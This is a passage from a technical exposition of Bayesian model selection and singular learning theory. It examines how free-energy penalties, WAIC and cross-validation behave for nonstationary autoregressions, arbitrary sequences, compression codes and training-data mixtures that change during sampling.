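All three uses of the sampling assumption fail for the random walk. At step t, the expected excess loss of a wrong ρ is ½(ρ − 1)²(t − 1), which increases with t, so there is no fixed population loss. Dividing by n² instead of n does not restore convergence, because S_n/n² approaches a random variable rather than a constant.

The fluctuations are not Gaussian in the limit either. They come from the sum of the martingale differences x_{t−1}e_t. For a random walk, expanding x_n² shows that this sum equals ½(x_n² − Σe_t²). Divided by n, it converges in distribution to ½(Z² − 1), where Z is a standard normal variable. Unlike a Gaussian variable, this limit is never below −½. The central limit theorem for martingale differences requires the sum of the conditional variances, suitably scaled, to converge to a constant, but here that sum is S_n, which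 stays random even after scaling.

Unlike the sampling distribution of ρ̂, the posterior is exactly normal for any data, with variance 1/(S_n + 1/τ²). *Large Sample Properties of Posterior Densities, Bayesian Information Criterion* (1998) gives conditions for asymptotic normality of the posterior in a general class of possibly nonstationary models. The paper supports an earlier argument by Sims and Uhlig that inference from the likelihood need not change when the data may be nonstationary. That argument concerns the shape of the posterior, but the normalising constant, and therefore the free energy, still depends on how fast the information accumulates.

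### Near the boundary

At n = 1,000 the three growth laws merge near ρ = 1. With τ = 1 and S_n at its mean, the penalty is 6.3 for ρ = 0.999 and 7.0 for ρ = 1.001, whereas the leading terms alone give 3.5 and 1.0. The accuracy of the leading terms depends on the size of n(ρ − 1), much as a slowly mixing Markov chain follows its limiting formula only once n is far beyond the mixing time.

Tao and Yu, in *Model Selection for Explosive Models*, show how this affects the choice between a unit-root model, where ρ is fixed at 1, and a model where ρ is free. They compared several criteria, including BIC, which subtracts ½ log n from the log-likelihood for each parameter, and AIC, which subtracts 1. In 10,000 simulated random walks of length 1,000, BIC selected the unit-root model 99 per cent of the time and AIC 82 per cent.

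For data with ρ = 1 + 1/n, BIC correctly chose the free model in 15 per cent of samples at n = 100 and 9 per cent at n = 1,000. BIC does worse with more data because the true ρ moves towards 1 as n grows, so the gain in log-likelihood, about ½S_n/n², stays bounded while BIC's penalty keeps rising. A penalty of log n would choose correctly even less often. AIC, whose penalty does not grow, was right about a third of the time at every sample length. When Tao and Yu used an estimator designed to reduce the bias of ρ̂, AIC's success rate at n = 1,000 fell from 34 to 11 per cent.

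If ρ stays at 1.01 while n grows, the problem disappears, because the gain in log-likelihood grows exponentially and eventually far exceeds any of the three kinds of penalty. BIC was right in 15 per cent of samples at n = 100, 48 per cent at n = 200 and 96 per cent at n = 500.

### A unit root in a singular model

Let ρ = 1 + ab, with a and b uniform between −½ and ½, and let the data be a random walk. The correct parameters are again two crossing lines. The exponent in the free energy integral is −½S_n a²b² plus a noise term, which is at most a random, bounded multiple of √(S_n a²b²). The inequality used for finite Markov chains therefore traps the integral between two simpler ones, with S_n in the place of n. Since a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2, the penalty is

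½ log S_n − log log S_n + O_p(1) = log n − log log n + O_p(1)

The unit root doubles the coefficient of log n, and the singularity adds the log log n term. With ρ = ½ + ab and stationary data, the penalty would be ½ log n − log log n. At n = 1,000, these leading terms come to 1.5, compared with 5.0 for log n − log log n in the unit-root case.

The bounded term is not small for this prior. If S_n equals its mean and ρ̂ is exactly 1, integrating over a and b gives a penalty of 3.2. A uniform prior on ρ over the same range, from ¾ to 5/4, gives 4.9. The first penalty is smaller because many pairs (a, b) give a ρ close to 1.

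In this example we can find λ from the geometry and then substitute S_n for n, because all the information grows at the same rate. In other models the rates differ. Suppose that y_t is pure noise, and a modeller predicts it as az_t + abx_t, where z_t is an independent standard normal series and x_t is a separate random walk. With a and b uniform between −1 and 1, the exponent is roughly −½(na² + n²a²b²), with the random factor in the second term set to 1. Integrating over a and then b gives a quantity of order (log n)/n, so the penalty is log n − log log n.

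No single loss function accounts for both terms here. If both series were stationary, the excess loss would be comparable to a²(1 + b²), which has λ = ½ and m = 1, and there would be no log log term. In the mixed case, the log log term comes from the range of b between about 1/√n and 1, where the random walk supplies most of the information about a. The definition of λ as the volume exponent of one fixed function K therefore needs a calculation that tracks the different rates, not just a change of sample size.

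### Phillips and Ploberger's theory

Econometricians worked out a general treatment of the regular case in the 1990s. Phillips and Ploberger (1996), in *An Asymtotic Theory of Bayesian Inference for Time Series*, study the Bayesian data density, the probability density that a model and prior together give to the observed series. Its negative logarithm is the free energy. They show that this density has the same exponential form in the limit for a wide class of likelihoods and priors, with no assumption about stationarity or about how fast estimates converge. In the autoregression, the ratio of the Bayesian density to the true one is, up to a bounded factor,

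exp(½S_n(ρ̂ − ρ)²) / √S_n

where ρ is the true value. The exponential measures how much better the fitted value does than the true one, and the denominator gives the penalty.

The Bayesian density also defines a forecasting model. In *Posterior Odds Testing for a Unit Root with Data-Based Model Selection*, Phillips and Ploberger derive this model by updating the estimates one observation at a time. They find that its coefficients vary over time and its error variance depends on the past. With a nearly flat prior, the forecast for x_{t+1} has mean ρ̂x_t and variance 1 + x_t²/S_t, where ρ̂ uses only the data up to time t. For ρ = 1.05, the variance approaches 1.05², about 1.10, although the noise variance is 1. Phillips and Ploberger also use the density to obtain a unit root test based on posterior odds and a model selection criterion called PIC, whose penalty depends on the information in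 the sample as well as the number of parameters.

*Empirical limits for time series econometric models* (Ploberger and Phillips, 2003) extends Rissanen's lower bound, half the parameter count times log n, to series with unit roots and to cointegrated series, which are individually nonstationary but have a stationary combination. The extended bound is proportional to the log determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which may be random. For practical purposes, the bound is (K/2) log n, where K replaces the parameter count and depends on the kind of data as well as the number of parameters.

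K for a single coefficient depends on how fast the sum of squares of the variable it multiplies grows with n. The sum grows as n for a stationary variable, so K = 1, and as n² for a random walk, so K = 2. For a time trend with values 1, 2, …, n, it is about n³/3, so K = 3. At n = 1,000 the leading penalties are 3.5, 6.9 and 10.4. Ploberger and Phillips report the same order, with the largest penalty for time trends, then random trends, then stationary variables. Their second theorem gives a bound of the same form for prediction, so forecasting a trend is harder even when the forecaster knows the correct form of the model.

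K can exceed the parameter count, but 2λ cannot when the prior is positive and the data are independent. The two corrections have different causes, and a formula based on the determinant of the Fisher information matrix cannot give λ. In the model with ρ = 1 + ab, that determinant is zero at every correct parameter, so its logarithm is not finite. The calculation with a and b therefore had to integrate over the whole neighbourhood of the two lines.

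### WAIC and cross-validation

Free energy compares models by their probability for all the data. A modeller who wants only good predictions needs an estimate of the loss on new data, and the training loss is too optimistic because the posterior has already adapted to the same observations. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, corrects for this:

W_n = T_n + (1/n) Σ V_i

Here T_n is the average of −log p(X_i | X₁, …, X_n), the loss of the Bayesian prediction on its own training data, and V_i is the posterior variance of log p(X_i | w). An observation whose probability varies a lot across the posterior has probably shifted the posterior towards parameters that fit it. Leave-one-out cross-validation reaches the same goal by removing each observation in turn, computing the posterior from the others, and scoring the prediction of the one removed.

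For independent samples, both methods recover the λ/n law. The expected training loss is L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n to leading order, where 2ν is the limiting expected value of ΣV_i. Adding ΣV_i/n to the training loss therefore gives an expected value of L(w₀) + λ/n, which is the expected loss on a new sample. In a regular realizable model with d parameters, λ and ν are both d/2. In Watanabe's matrix simulations, where the model is singular, WAIC and leave-one-out both gave 0.118 on average, close to the actual mean error of 0.117.

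Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proves that the two estimates agree on each data set up to an error of order 1/n². The first step of the proof uses independence, which makes a left-out observation a fresh draw for a model trained on the other n − 1. The expected cross-validation loss therefore equals the expected prediction loss at sample size n − 1. Watanabe also finds a weakness in both methods. The prediction error and its estimate add up to 2λ/n to leading order, so a data set that produces unusually bad predictions also produces an unusually favourable estimate.

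In his 2022 paper, Watanabe says that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree asymptotically for independent or exchangeable data but not otherwise. His example is regression, where a model predicts an output y from an input x. If the pairs (x, y) are independent draws, both methods estimate the loss on a new pair. If the inputs are fixed and only the outputs are random, the target is the average loss on new outputs at the same inputs. WAIC remains valid for this target, but leave-one-out cross-validation does not.

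An example with one influential input shows why. Suppose we fit a line through the origin with unknown slope, noise variance 1 and a flat prior on the slope. Of 100 fixed inputs, 99 equal 1 and one equals 10. The total expected excess loss over these inputs is 0.45. On average, WAIC gives 0.49 and leave-one-out gives 0.60. Leaving out the input at 10 removes about half of the information about the slope, and the prediction is then scored at that input, where an error in the slope has the largest effect. This would be a reasonable test if we expected new inputs far from the old ones, but here the inputs are fixed.

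### The same criteria on an autoregression

An autoregression fits neither description, because its inputs are its own past outputs. When |ρ| < 1, WAIC's correction is still right to leading order. On average, the training loss is 1/(2n) below the loss at the true ρ, and the expected loss of the next forecast is 1/(2n) above it. The required correction is therefore 1/n, and WAIC adds about this much because the variances V_t sum to about 1. Dependence between observations does not affect this result because the model conditions on the past correctly, so the successive errors are independent.

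For a random walk, the variances still add up to about 1, but the expected excess loss of the next forecast is now 1/n and the training loss is again too low, so WAIC's correction is too small. The shortfall is much larger at ρ = 1.05, where WAIC adds on the order of 0.001 per observation at n = 1,000 but the next forecast has an excess loss of 0.049. This is because WAIC averages over inputs already seen, and in an explosive series the next input is larger than nearly all of them.

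Watanabe considered the available methods for time series incomplete and pointed to leave-future-out cross-validation, from a 2020 paper by Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari. This method fits a model to the first L observations, scores its forecast of the next one, adds that observation to the data, and repeats to the end of the series, so each forecast uses only earlier observations.

By the chain rule of probability, the one-step scores add up to F_n − F_L. For L = 500 and n = 1,000, the expected excess of this sum over the true model's is about ½ log 2, or 0.35, in the stationary case, 0.69 for the random walk and 24.4 for ρ = 1.05. The method therefore reflects all three growth laws, even if the modeller does not know which one applies. Its drawbacks are that it requires up to n − L separate posteriors and makes most forecasts from less than the full data. In the stationary case, the average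 excess over those 500 forecasts is 0.0007, compared with 0.0005 for a forecast from all 1,000 observations. The choice of L matters because the method discards F_L, the part of the free energy from the first L observations.

### The covariance-corrected WAIC

*Covariance-Corrected WAIC for Bayesian Sequential Data Models* (Kadhem, 2025) proposes a remedy that takes less computation, an earlier form of the criterion described in the section on Markov chains. It scores each observation given its past and has the same penalty, the posterior variance of the whole log-likelihood. Kadhem argues that WAIC ignores the covariances between terms and so underestimates complexity when data are dependent.

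The stationary autoregression contradicts this. The log-likelihood varies over the posterior as −½S_n(ρ − ρ̂)², which is −½ times the square of a nearly standard normal variable. Its variance is ½, but the required correction is 1. Including the covariances therefore halves a penalty that was already correct, as it does with independent normal observations.

Watanabe's 2010 paper contains the general formula for independent data. It analyses a version of the deviance information criterion, another estimate of prediction error, with a penalty of twice the posterior variance of the whole log-likelihood. This version is correct in regular realizable models, so the variance there must be about d/2, compared with d for WAIC's sum. Kadhem's criterion omits the factor of two, so its correction only cancels the optimism of the training loss. A correct regular model therefore has the same expected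 score, to order 1/n, however many unnecessary parameters it has. Restoring the factor would not be enough for singular models, because Watanabe finds that the deviance criterion generally has the wrong expected value for them.

Kadhem also states two limit theorems for stationary data whose dependence fades quickly. In the first, the criterion divided by n converges to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the model. This divergence is zero for a correct model, but with independent standard normal data the criterion divided by n converges to 2.84, twice the entropy. In the second, the criterion plus twice the sum of the log forecast probabilities is within order n^(−1/2) of a block version of the leave-future-out score. But the criterion and twice that sum nearly cancel, while the score is a sum of n log-probabilities, so the difference grows in proportion to n. The theorems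 as stated therefore do not support the new penalty.

The experiments are more favourable. Kadhem simulated hidden Markov models with two or three states and normal readings, and let each criterion choose between two and five states. These are the success rates for two true states:

| Length | Probability of staying in a state | Corrected WAIC | WAIC | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 85% | 60% | 65% |
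| 100 | 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 97% | 88% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 93% | 82% | 85% |

The corrected criterion performed best in every setting, including those with three true states. But when the probability of staying is 0.50, the next state does not depend on the current one, so the readings are independent. At length 100, the advantage over WAIC is 25 percentage points both in that case and under strong dependence. At length 500, it is 9 points in the independent case and 11 under strong dependence. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than correcting for dependence. One possible cause is that when the model has surplus states, the posterior spreads over a singular set or several separate regions, and the variance of the whole log-likelihood can be large.

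Kadhem's one real data set, the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, is consistent with this. With two states, the new penalty is 4.15 and WAIC's is 7.61, close to the one-half ratio expected in a regular model. With five states, the new penalty is 62.50 and WAIC's is 19.12. The new criterion selects two states, the number that earlier studies favoured, and WAIC selects five. However, the sampler's output for five states was equivalent to only about 7.5 independent draws, too few to estimate a variance reliably. The two scores also differ in more than their penalties, since subtracting twice the penalty from each score at two states leaves 2,090.4 for the new criterion and 2,083.5 for WAIC.

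Kadhem leaves nonstationary series to future work. The assumption of fading dependence excludes both the random walk and the explosive autoregression, where WAIC's correction is too small.

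## The code length of an arbitrary sequence

The penalties for the autoregressions grew at three different rates, but in every case the losses of the one-step forecasts added up to the free energy. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any sequence x₁, …, x_n:

F_n = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Each term is the loss of a Bayesian forecast, which averages the model's predictions over the posterior from the earlier symbols. For the coin with a uniform prior, the forecast probability of heads after h heads in t tosses is (h + 1)/(t + 2). If ten tosses alternate, starting with heads, the forecast probabilities of the actual results are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Their product is 1/2772, so F_n is 7.93, as before.

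F_n is also the length of a code. A sender and a receiver who share the model and prior can compute the same forecasts, and arithmetic coding turns these forecasts into a binary message at most two bits longer than F_n/log 2. For the alternating tosses, F_n/log 2 is 11.4 bits, which is more than the 10 bits needed to list the results directly, because the coin model cannot express alternation. The receiver can decode the message whatever process produced the sequence, and sampling assumptions matter only for predicting its length.

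### The volume bound

Take any reference parameter w* and any c > 0. Let V_n(c) be the prior probability of the parameters whose total loss on this sequence, nL_n(w), is at most nL_n(w*) + c. On that set the integrand exp(−nL_n(w)) is at least exp(−nL_n(w*) − c). Dropping the rest of the integral gives

F_n ≤ nL_n(w*) + c − log V_n(c)

For 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the best parameter is w* = ½. With c = ½, the parameters whose code length is within c of the best form an interval of width 0.0316, so the penalty is at most 0.5 − ln 0.0316 ≈ 3.95. The exact value is 3.23.

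If w* has the lowest loss on the sequence, the volumes for all values of c together determine the free energy exactly:

F_n = nL_n(w*) − log ∫₀^∞ e^(−c) V_n(c) dc

This holds because e^(−E) is the integral of e^(−c) over all c above E. The penalty is therefore λ log n to leading order only if these volumes shrink as n^(−λ). They shrink exponentially in the explosive autoregression, and they stop shrinking for the machine that breaks and is never repaired.

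A sequence can have a λ log n penalty even if it has no population loss. Suppose a coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so L_n(w) never converges. Yet the penalty relative to the best parameter for the first n tosses stays about 0.2 below ½ log n, because the width of the interval of good parameters still shrinks as 1/√n.

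The singular coin, whose chance of heads is ½ + ab, behaves differently on the same record. After 699,050 tosses there are equal numbers of heads and tails, the best parameters form two crossing lines, and the penalty is 3.9. After 1,048,575 tosses a third of the tosses are heads, the best parameters form a smooth curve, and the penalty is 7.0. The penalty falls to 4.2 after 1,398,100 tosses, when the numbers are equal again. The log log n term keeps appearing and disappearing, so this record has no single multiplicity.

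*From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, derives a related bound for neural networks that label inputs, without assuming anything about how the inputs arise. The bound uses the volume, as a share of the prior, of parameters whose log-probabilities are within ε of a reference network's on every possible input. The inductor's total expected loss is at most the reference network's loss, plus nε, minus the logarithm of that share.

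Since the match must hold on all inputs, the bound also covers a network trained on outdoor photographs and tested on indoor ones. A parameter that affects only indoor photographs adds nothing to the learning coefficient for outdoor data, but it reduces the volume of matching parameters. The bound is looser for ordinary data. In the coin example, matching both log-probabilities to within ε confines w to an interval of width proportional to ε. With ε = 1/n, this adds log n to the code length, twice the usual ½ log n. The post leaves open whether the volume for real networks shrinks as a power of ε.

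### The Solomonoff distribution

Troiani and Murfet connect the free energy to a code that does not depend on any one statistical model. The code uses the Solomonoff distribution M(z), which is the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with the string z when it is fed random bits. A program of ℓ bits that produces such output contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(z), so strings with short programs are likely.

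Some of those programs are samplers, which use part of their random input to choose a parameter and the rest to generate data. Troiani and Murfet construct one for each computable Bayesian model. Choosing a real-valued parameter exactly would take infinitely many bits, and a fixed grid would become too coarse as n grew, so their machine chooses the parameter gradually. Before producing the t-th block of output, it repeatedly picks a smaller cell of parameter space at random inside the current one, in proportion to prior probability, until the log-probability of any block varies by at most 1/t² across the cell. It then samples the block using the parameter at the cell's centre.

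In their example, the parameters w₁ and w₂ lie in the unit square and the chance of a 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The machine samples the first bit using the centre of the square. It then picks one of the four quadrants and samples the second bit using its centre. It halves the sides twice more and samples both the third and fourth bits using the centre of the resulting cell, which has side 1/8.

The total error in the log-probability of a string is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6, or 1.64. The machine therefore produces any string with the Bayesian probability exp(−F_n), to within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2. The universal computer can run this machine from a description of some length ℓ, so

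−log M(z) ≤ F_n + ℓ log 2 + π²/6

This inequality holds for every string z and every n if the model's parameter set is compact and its block probabilities are computable, vary at a bounded rate with the parameters, and stay above a fixed positive number.

A second inequality replaces F_n with Watanabe's formula, which contains λ log n. This replacement requires his assumptions, including independent draws, so only the first inequality applies to an arbitrary string.

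Both are upper bounds, and M can give a much shorter code. A short program can print alternating heads and tails endlessly, so −log M stays bounded on that sequence, while F_n for the coin model grows as n log 2. The λ log n term is unnecessary even for independent tosses of a fair coin. A program that copies its random input to its output has fixed length and samples a fair coin, so −log M exceeds n log 2 by at most a constant. The constants can be large. A description of 1,000 bits adds 693 nats, compared with 6.9 for ½ log n at a million tosses.

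Troiani and Murfet's models multiply the probabilities of successive blocks, so they treat the blocks as independent given the parameter. Because the proof compares the block probabilities one at a time, it should extend to models where each block's probability depends on the earlier output, if the same conditions hold uniformly over all pasts.

### Two-part codes

Unlike the sequential code, a two-part code specifies a parameter. The sender first transmits a distribution from the model, then the data encoded with that distribution. For 1,000 tosses, the sender could choose from 32 evenly spaced values of w, which takes 5 bits, or 3.47 nats. The nearest value is within 1/64 of the observed frequency, so if that frequency is near one half, encoding the data with the nearest value instead adds at most about 0.49 nats. The total penalty is at most 3.96 nats. A finer grid would add more to the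 length of the first part than it saved in the second, and a coarser one would fit the data worse.

A mixture code based on the same distributions and weights is never longer on any sequence, because the mixture's probability includes the contribution of the distribution the sender would have chosen.

An evenly spaced grid of parameters wastes bits in a singular model, where many parameters give the same distribution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) therefore places the grid on the distributions instead, with a spacing of order 1/n in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A distribution that takes up a larger share of parameter space gets a shorter codeword. The paper proves that the resulting code is longer than one based on the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term.

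The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and come from a finite set of outcomes, that the source is realizable, that probabilities are above a fixed minimum, and that Watanabe's technical conditions hold. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. For pretraining, they treat each window of text as one sample, as Chen and Murfet do.

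Their main experiment tested whether networks with larger LLC estimates are harder to compress. They took checkpoints of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They then found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose with the LLC estimate, and straight lines fitted over ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but less regular pattern. Removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare with the LLC.

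The correlation is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate with compressibility within one model's run. The size of the effect does not match the theory either. Urdshals and colleagues compare the volume of a rounding cell with that of the low-loss region and derive that each weight needs (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the tolerated loss. Their LLC estimates are in the hundreds, so for the largest model the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas any rounding scheme of this kind uses at least one bit. Comparing volumes ignores shape, and a cell with a smaller volume than the low-loss region can still extend outside it if the region is long and thin.

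### Predictive information

The volume bound applies to one sequence at a time. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) studies the average over all sequences that a stationary source can produce. The entropy of N consecutive symbols is S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N), where S₁ grows more slowly than N. The information that N past symbols provide about the next N′ is S(N) + S(N′) − S(N + N′). The linear parts cancel, and as N′ goes to infinity this information approaches S₁(N), the predictive information. Its increase from one step to the next is the expected excess loss of the next forecast, so summing the learning curve gives the predictive information.

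Suppose the data come from the model, with a parameter drawn from the prior. Then S(N) is the expected free energy. If the samples are also independent given the parameter, S₁(N) is the expected penalty.

The predictive information can stay finite, grow as log N or grow as a power of N. Bialek and colleagues simulated a billion-symbol binary sequence of each kind. In the first, a fixed rule linked each symbol to its neighbours, and S₁ was constant. In the second, the strength of the link changed at random every 400,000 symbols, so there was always one number to learn, and S₁ grew logarithmically. In the third, symbols were linked over many distances, with strengths that changed in the same way but were weaker on average for distant links. Longer stretches revealed more of these links, and S₁ grew as a power of N.

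The weather chain shows the first two cases. If the forecaster knows that each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.9, the whole past provides 0.37 nats of information about the future, all of it contained in the current day's weather. If the two transition probabilities are unknown, the past also provides information about them, and S₁ grows as log N.

In a regular model with K parameters, S₁ grows as (K/2) log N. Bialek and colleagues derive this from the prior probability of models within divergence D of the truth, which shrinks as D^(K/2). When the description is redundant, they replace K with a dimension d, defined so that the exponent is d/2, which corresponds to λ. But S₁ averages over true parameters drawn from the prior, and the most singular ones usually have prior probability zero. For the coin with chance of heads ½ + ab, S₁ grows as ½ log N with no log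 log N term, because ab = 0 has prior probability zero.

They extend the logarithmic law to dependent samples, including processes with unlimited memory, under two conditions. First, the predictive information that remains once the parameters are known must stay bounded. Second, the divergence between the sequence distributions for two parameters must grow in proportion to N. A random walk with unknown ρ violates the second condition, because this divergence grows as N². The second condition allows errors that are small compared with N, so a full proof would need tighter control near the true parameters, as for general Markov chains.

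If the symbols still have long-range dependence once the parameters are known, and that dependence contributes (K*/2) log N, the coefficient of log N becomes (K + K*)/2. S₁ alone is not enough to separate the two contributions. The same process can be described as having either a hidden quantity that affects every symbol or long-range links between symbols.

**Power-law growth.** With infinitely many parameters, the prior probability of models within D of the truth can shrink faster than any power of D, for example as exp(−B/D^μ). The volume bound with c = ND then gives a penalty of about ND + B/D^μ. The penalty is smallest when D is proportional to N^(−1/(μ+1)), and it then grows as N^(μ/(μ+1)), or √N when μ = 1. No fixed λ can describe this growth or the power-law learning curves for text.

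### Measurements on text

In recent measurements, long prose documents fall in the power-law case, at least over the lengths tested. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used four open-weight language models to encode a stretch of text twice, once with the preceding stretch of equal length as context and once without. The reduction in code length estimates the predictive information. Over three orders of magnitude in length, it grew as a power of the length, with exponent 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to μ = 1.5. When the lengths of the two stretches were varied separately, the results fell onto a single curve after rescaling, as expected if the dependence has the same form at every scale.

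Computer code and formal proofs in the language Lean did not follow a single power law. For code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand bytes. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the code length per character of web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, while that of poems seemed to level off.

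A language model's saving does not equal the true mutual information and may not bound it, although the four models gave similar exponents. The growth could slow at lengths beyond those measured. If it continued forever in one unbroken text, no finite-parameter model that meets Bialek's two conditions could reproduce the source. Watanabe's theorem would still apply to independent text windows of a fixed length.

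## A data mixture that changes during sampling

Text windows can be independent but come from different distributions. Developers draw them from several sources, such as web text, code and mathematics, and often change the proportions during training. Suppose two sources, with population losses L₁ and L₂, supply n₁ and n₂ of the n samples.

### Counts matter and order does not

Let L̂₁(w) and L̂₂(w) be the average losses over the samples from each source. A model that multiplies one factor per sample gives a posterior proportional to

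φ(w) exp(−n₁L̂₁(w) − n₂L̂₂(w))

This expression does not depend on the order of the samples, so a modeller who sees all the web text before any code ends with the same posterior and free energy as one who sees the same samples shuffled.

The order of the data affects only the path to the final posterior. For example, a coin model with a uniform prior is fitted to 50 tosses from a source that always gives heads and 50 from a source that always gives tails. F_n is 71.40 in any order. If all the heads come first, the first 50 forecasts contribute 3.93 and the last 50 contribute 67.47. If heads and tails alternate so that each half contains 25 of each, the first half contributes 36.40 and the second contributes 35.00.

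Order invariance requires both a product likelihood and exact Bayesian updating. In gradient training, the final weights can depend on the order of the data.

### The learning coefficient of a fixed mixture

If each sample comes from source j with a fixed probability π_j, the samples are independent draws from one mixture, and Watanabe's theorem needs no change. A developer may instead fix the counts at n_j = π_j n. The samples are then not identically distributed, but their average expected loss is still

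L(w) = π₁L₁(w) + π₂L₂(w)

Fixing the counts removes one kind of randomness, so it cannot increase the variance of the empirical loss differences. If the theorem's other conditions hold, the coefficient λ is therefore the volume exponent of this weighted loss in both cases.

Suppose the sources share an optimum, meaning that some parameter minimises both losses. Let K₁ and K₂ be the two excess losses, so that K = π₁K₁ + π₂K₂. Any parameter with K ≤ ε also has K₁ ≤ ε/π₁ and K₂ ≤ ε/π₂. Up to a constant factor in ε, the near-optimal parameters for the mixture are therefore a subset of those for each source, so λ for the mixture is at least as large as λ for either source alone.

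The proportions do not affect λ as long as both are positive, because K lies between constant multiples of K₁ + K₂. Reducing code from 50 per cent of the mixture to 1 per cent leaves λ unchanged, but removing it can lower λ.

The simplest example is K₁ = a² and K₂ = b², as in a model with one parameter for each of two languages. Each source alone has λ = ½. The mixture has λ = 1 by Watanabe's rule for sums.

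If the sources disagree about the best parameter, the mixture's coefficient can be lower than either source's. For example, suppose the model is a Cauchy distribution with density proportional to 1/(1 + (x − u)²), and one source always produces +1 while the other always produces −1. Each source alone has λ = ½. With equal counts, the average loss is ½ log(4 + u⁴) plus a constant. Near its minimum at u = 0, this loss rises only as the fourth power of u, so λ = ¼.

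Fixing the counts matters in this example. If each sample instead comes from a source chosen at random, the counts differ by order √n. This imbalance moves the best u away from zero by order n^(−1/6) and lowers the total loss by order n^(1/3), far more than ¼ log n. Watanabe's relatively finite variance condition fails here because, near u = 0, the log-likelihood ratio of one sample is about ±u, and its mean square u² is much larger than the excess loss of about u⁴/8.

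### Proportions that drift

With K₁ = a² and K₂ = b², the exponent in the free energy integral is −(n₁a² + n₂b²), apart from noise. The integral factorises, and for a uniform prior the penalty is

½ log n₁ + ½ log n₂ + O_p(1)

Its growth depends on how fast the second source accumulates samples.

| Samples from source two | Growth of the penalty | ½ log n₁ + ½ log n₂ at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
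| n/2 | log n | 13.1 |
| n/100 | log n | 11.5 |
| √n | ¾ log n | 10.4 |
| log n | ½ log n + ½ log log n | 8.2 |
| 10 | ½ log n | 8.1 |

When n₂ = √n, the coefficient of ¾ matches that of neither source nor their mixture. When n₂ = log n, the term ½ log log n would require a multiplicity of one half, which no fixed loss can have because the multiplicity is a positive integer. Data at a single sample size would not be enough to distinguish a constant 1 per cent share from one that shrinks as 1/√n.

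A changing mixture may also have no single learning coefficient. Suppose that two sources alternate in phases, and that each phase lasts until the total number of samples, n, is the square of its value at the start of the phase. At the end of a phase, the other source has supplied about √n samples, and the penalty is about ¾ log n. When the two sources' counts become equal during the next phase, the penalty is close to log n. The ratio of the penalty to log n therefore keeps moving between ¾ and 1. As with a unit root, the cause is the rate at which information about each parameter accumulates.

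When no single parameter is best for every source, a changing mixture also moves the optimum. If two coins have chances of heads 0.3 and 0.6, the best single value is 0.45 for equal counts and 0.33 when the first coin supplies 90 per cent of the tosses. The formula must then compare F_n with the best parameter for the counts so far. Using one value for all sources also adds a loss proportional to n. For the two coins with equal counts, this loss is 0.046 nats per toss, or 46 nats at n = 1,000, while a second parameter would add a penalty of only about 3 nats.

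### Two solutions and two phases

A change of mixture can also change which region of parameter space holds most of the posterior. Suppose that a model has two candidate solutions. Solution A has an excess loss of 0 per sample in phase one and 0.010 in phase two, with λ = 5. Solution B has 0.002 in phase one and 0 in phase two, with λ = 20. Apart from bounded terms and a loss common to both, their local free energies are

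F_A = 0.010 n₂ + 5 log(n₁ + n₂)

F_B = 0.002 n₁ + 20 log(n₁ + n₂)

Solution A leads throughout phase one, because it has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient. After 10,000 phase-one samples, B overtakes A when

0.010 n₂ = 20 + 15 log(10,000 + n₂)

The solution is about 17,300 phase-two samples. With no first phase, B would need about 14,400. The first phase therefore delays the change by nearly 3,000 samples. About 2,000 of these offset the 20 nats that B lost in phase one, and the rest come from the larger total sample size in the logarithm.

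Reversing the phases gives the same tie. After 17,300 phase-two samples alone, B leads by about 27 nats, and 10,000 phase-one samples then remove that lead. Only the final counts matter to a Bayesian learner, so the delay in the original order is not a lasting effect of early data.

These figures assume that every sample helps constrain every direction that contributes to λ. If only phase-two data constrained B's additional directions, their penalty would be 15 log n₂, and the change would come after about 16,600 phase-two samples.

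If the sources instead arrive in fixed proportions, A wins in the long run when phase-two data make up less than one sixth of the total, and B wins when they make up more. At exactly one sixth, two distributions have the same average loss. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) derives the free energy and prediction loss for such ties, which the usual theorem excludes.

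Ties need separate treatment because random variation in the sample can decide which solution gets most of the posterior mass, however large n becomes. For a rough calculation, suppose that A is exactly right for source one, B is exactly right for source two, and their predictions are close. The variance of a log-likelihood ratio is then about twice the divergence, so the random difference between the solutions' total losses has a standard deviation of about 0.082√n. At 10⁸ samples this is about 820 nats, while the difference in penalties, 15 log n, is 276 nats.

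### Training inputs that differ from test inputs

A model may also have to make predictions on a different mixture from the one it was trained on. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs x changes between training and testing, while the distribution of the output y given x stays the same. For example, a hospital with mostly old patients might use a diagnostic model trained mostly on young ones.

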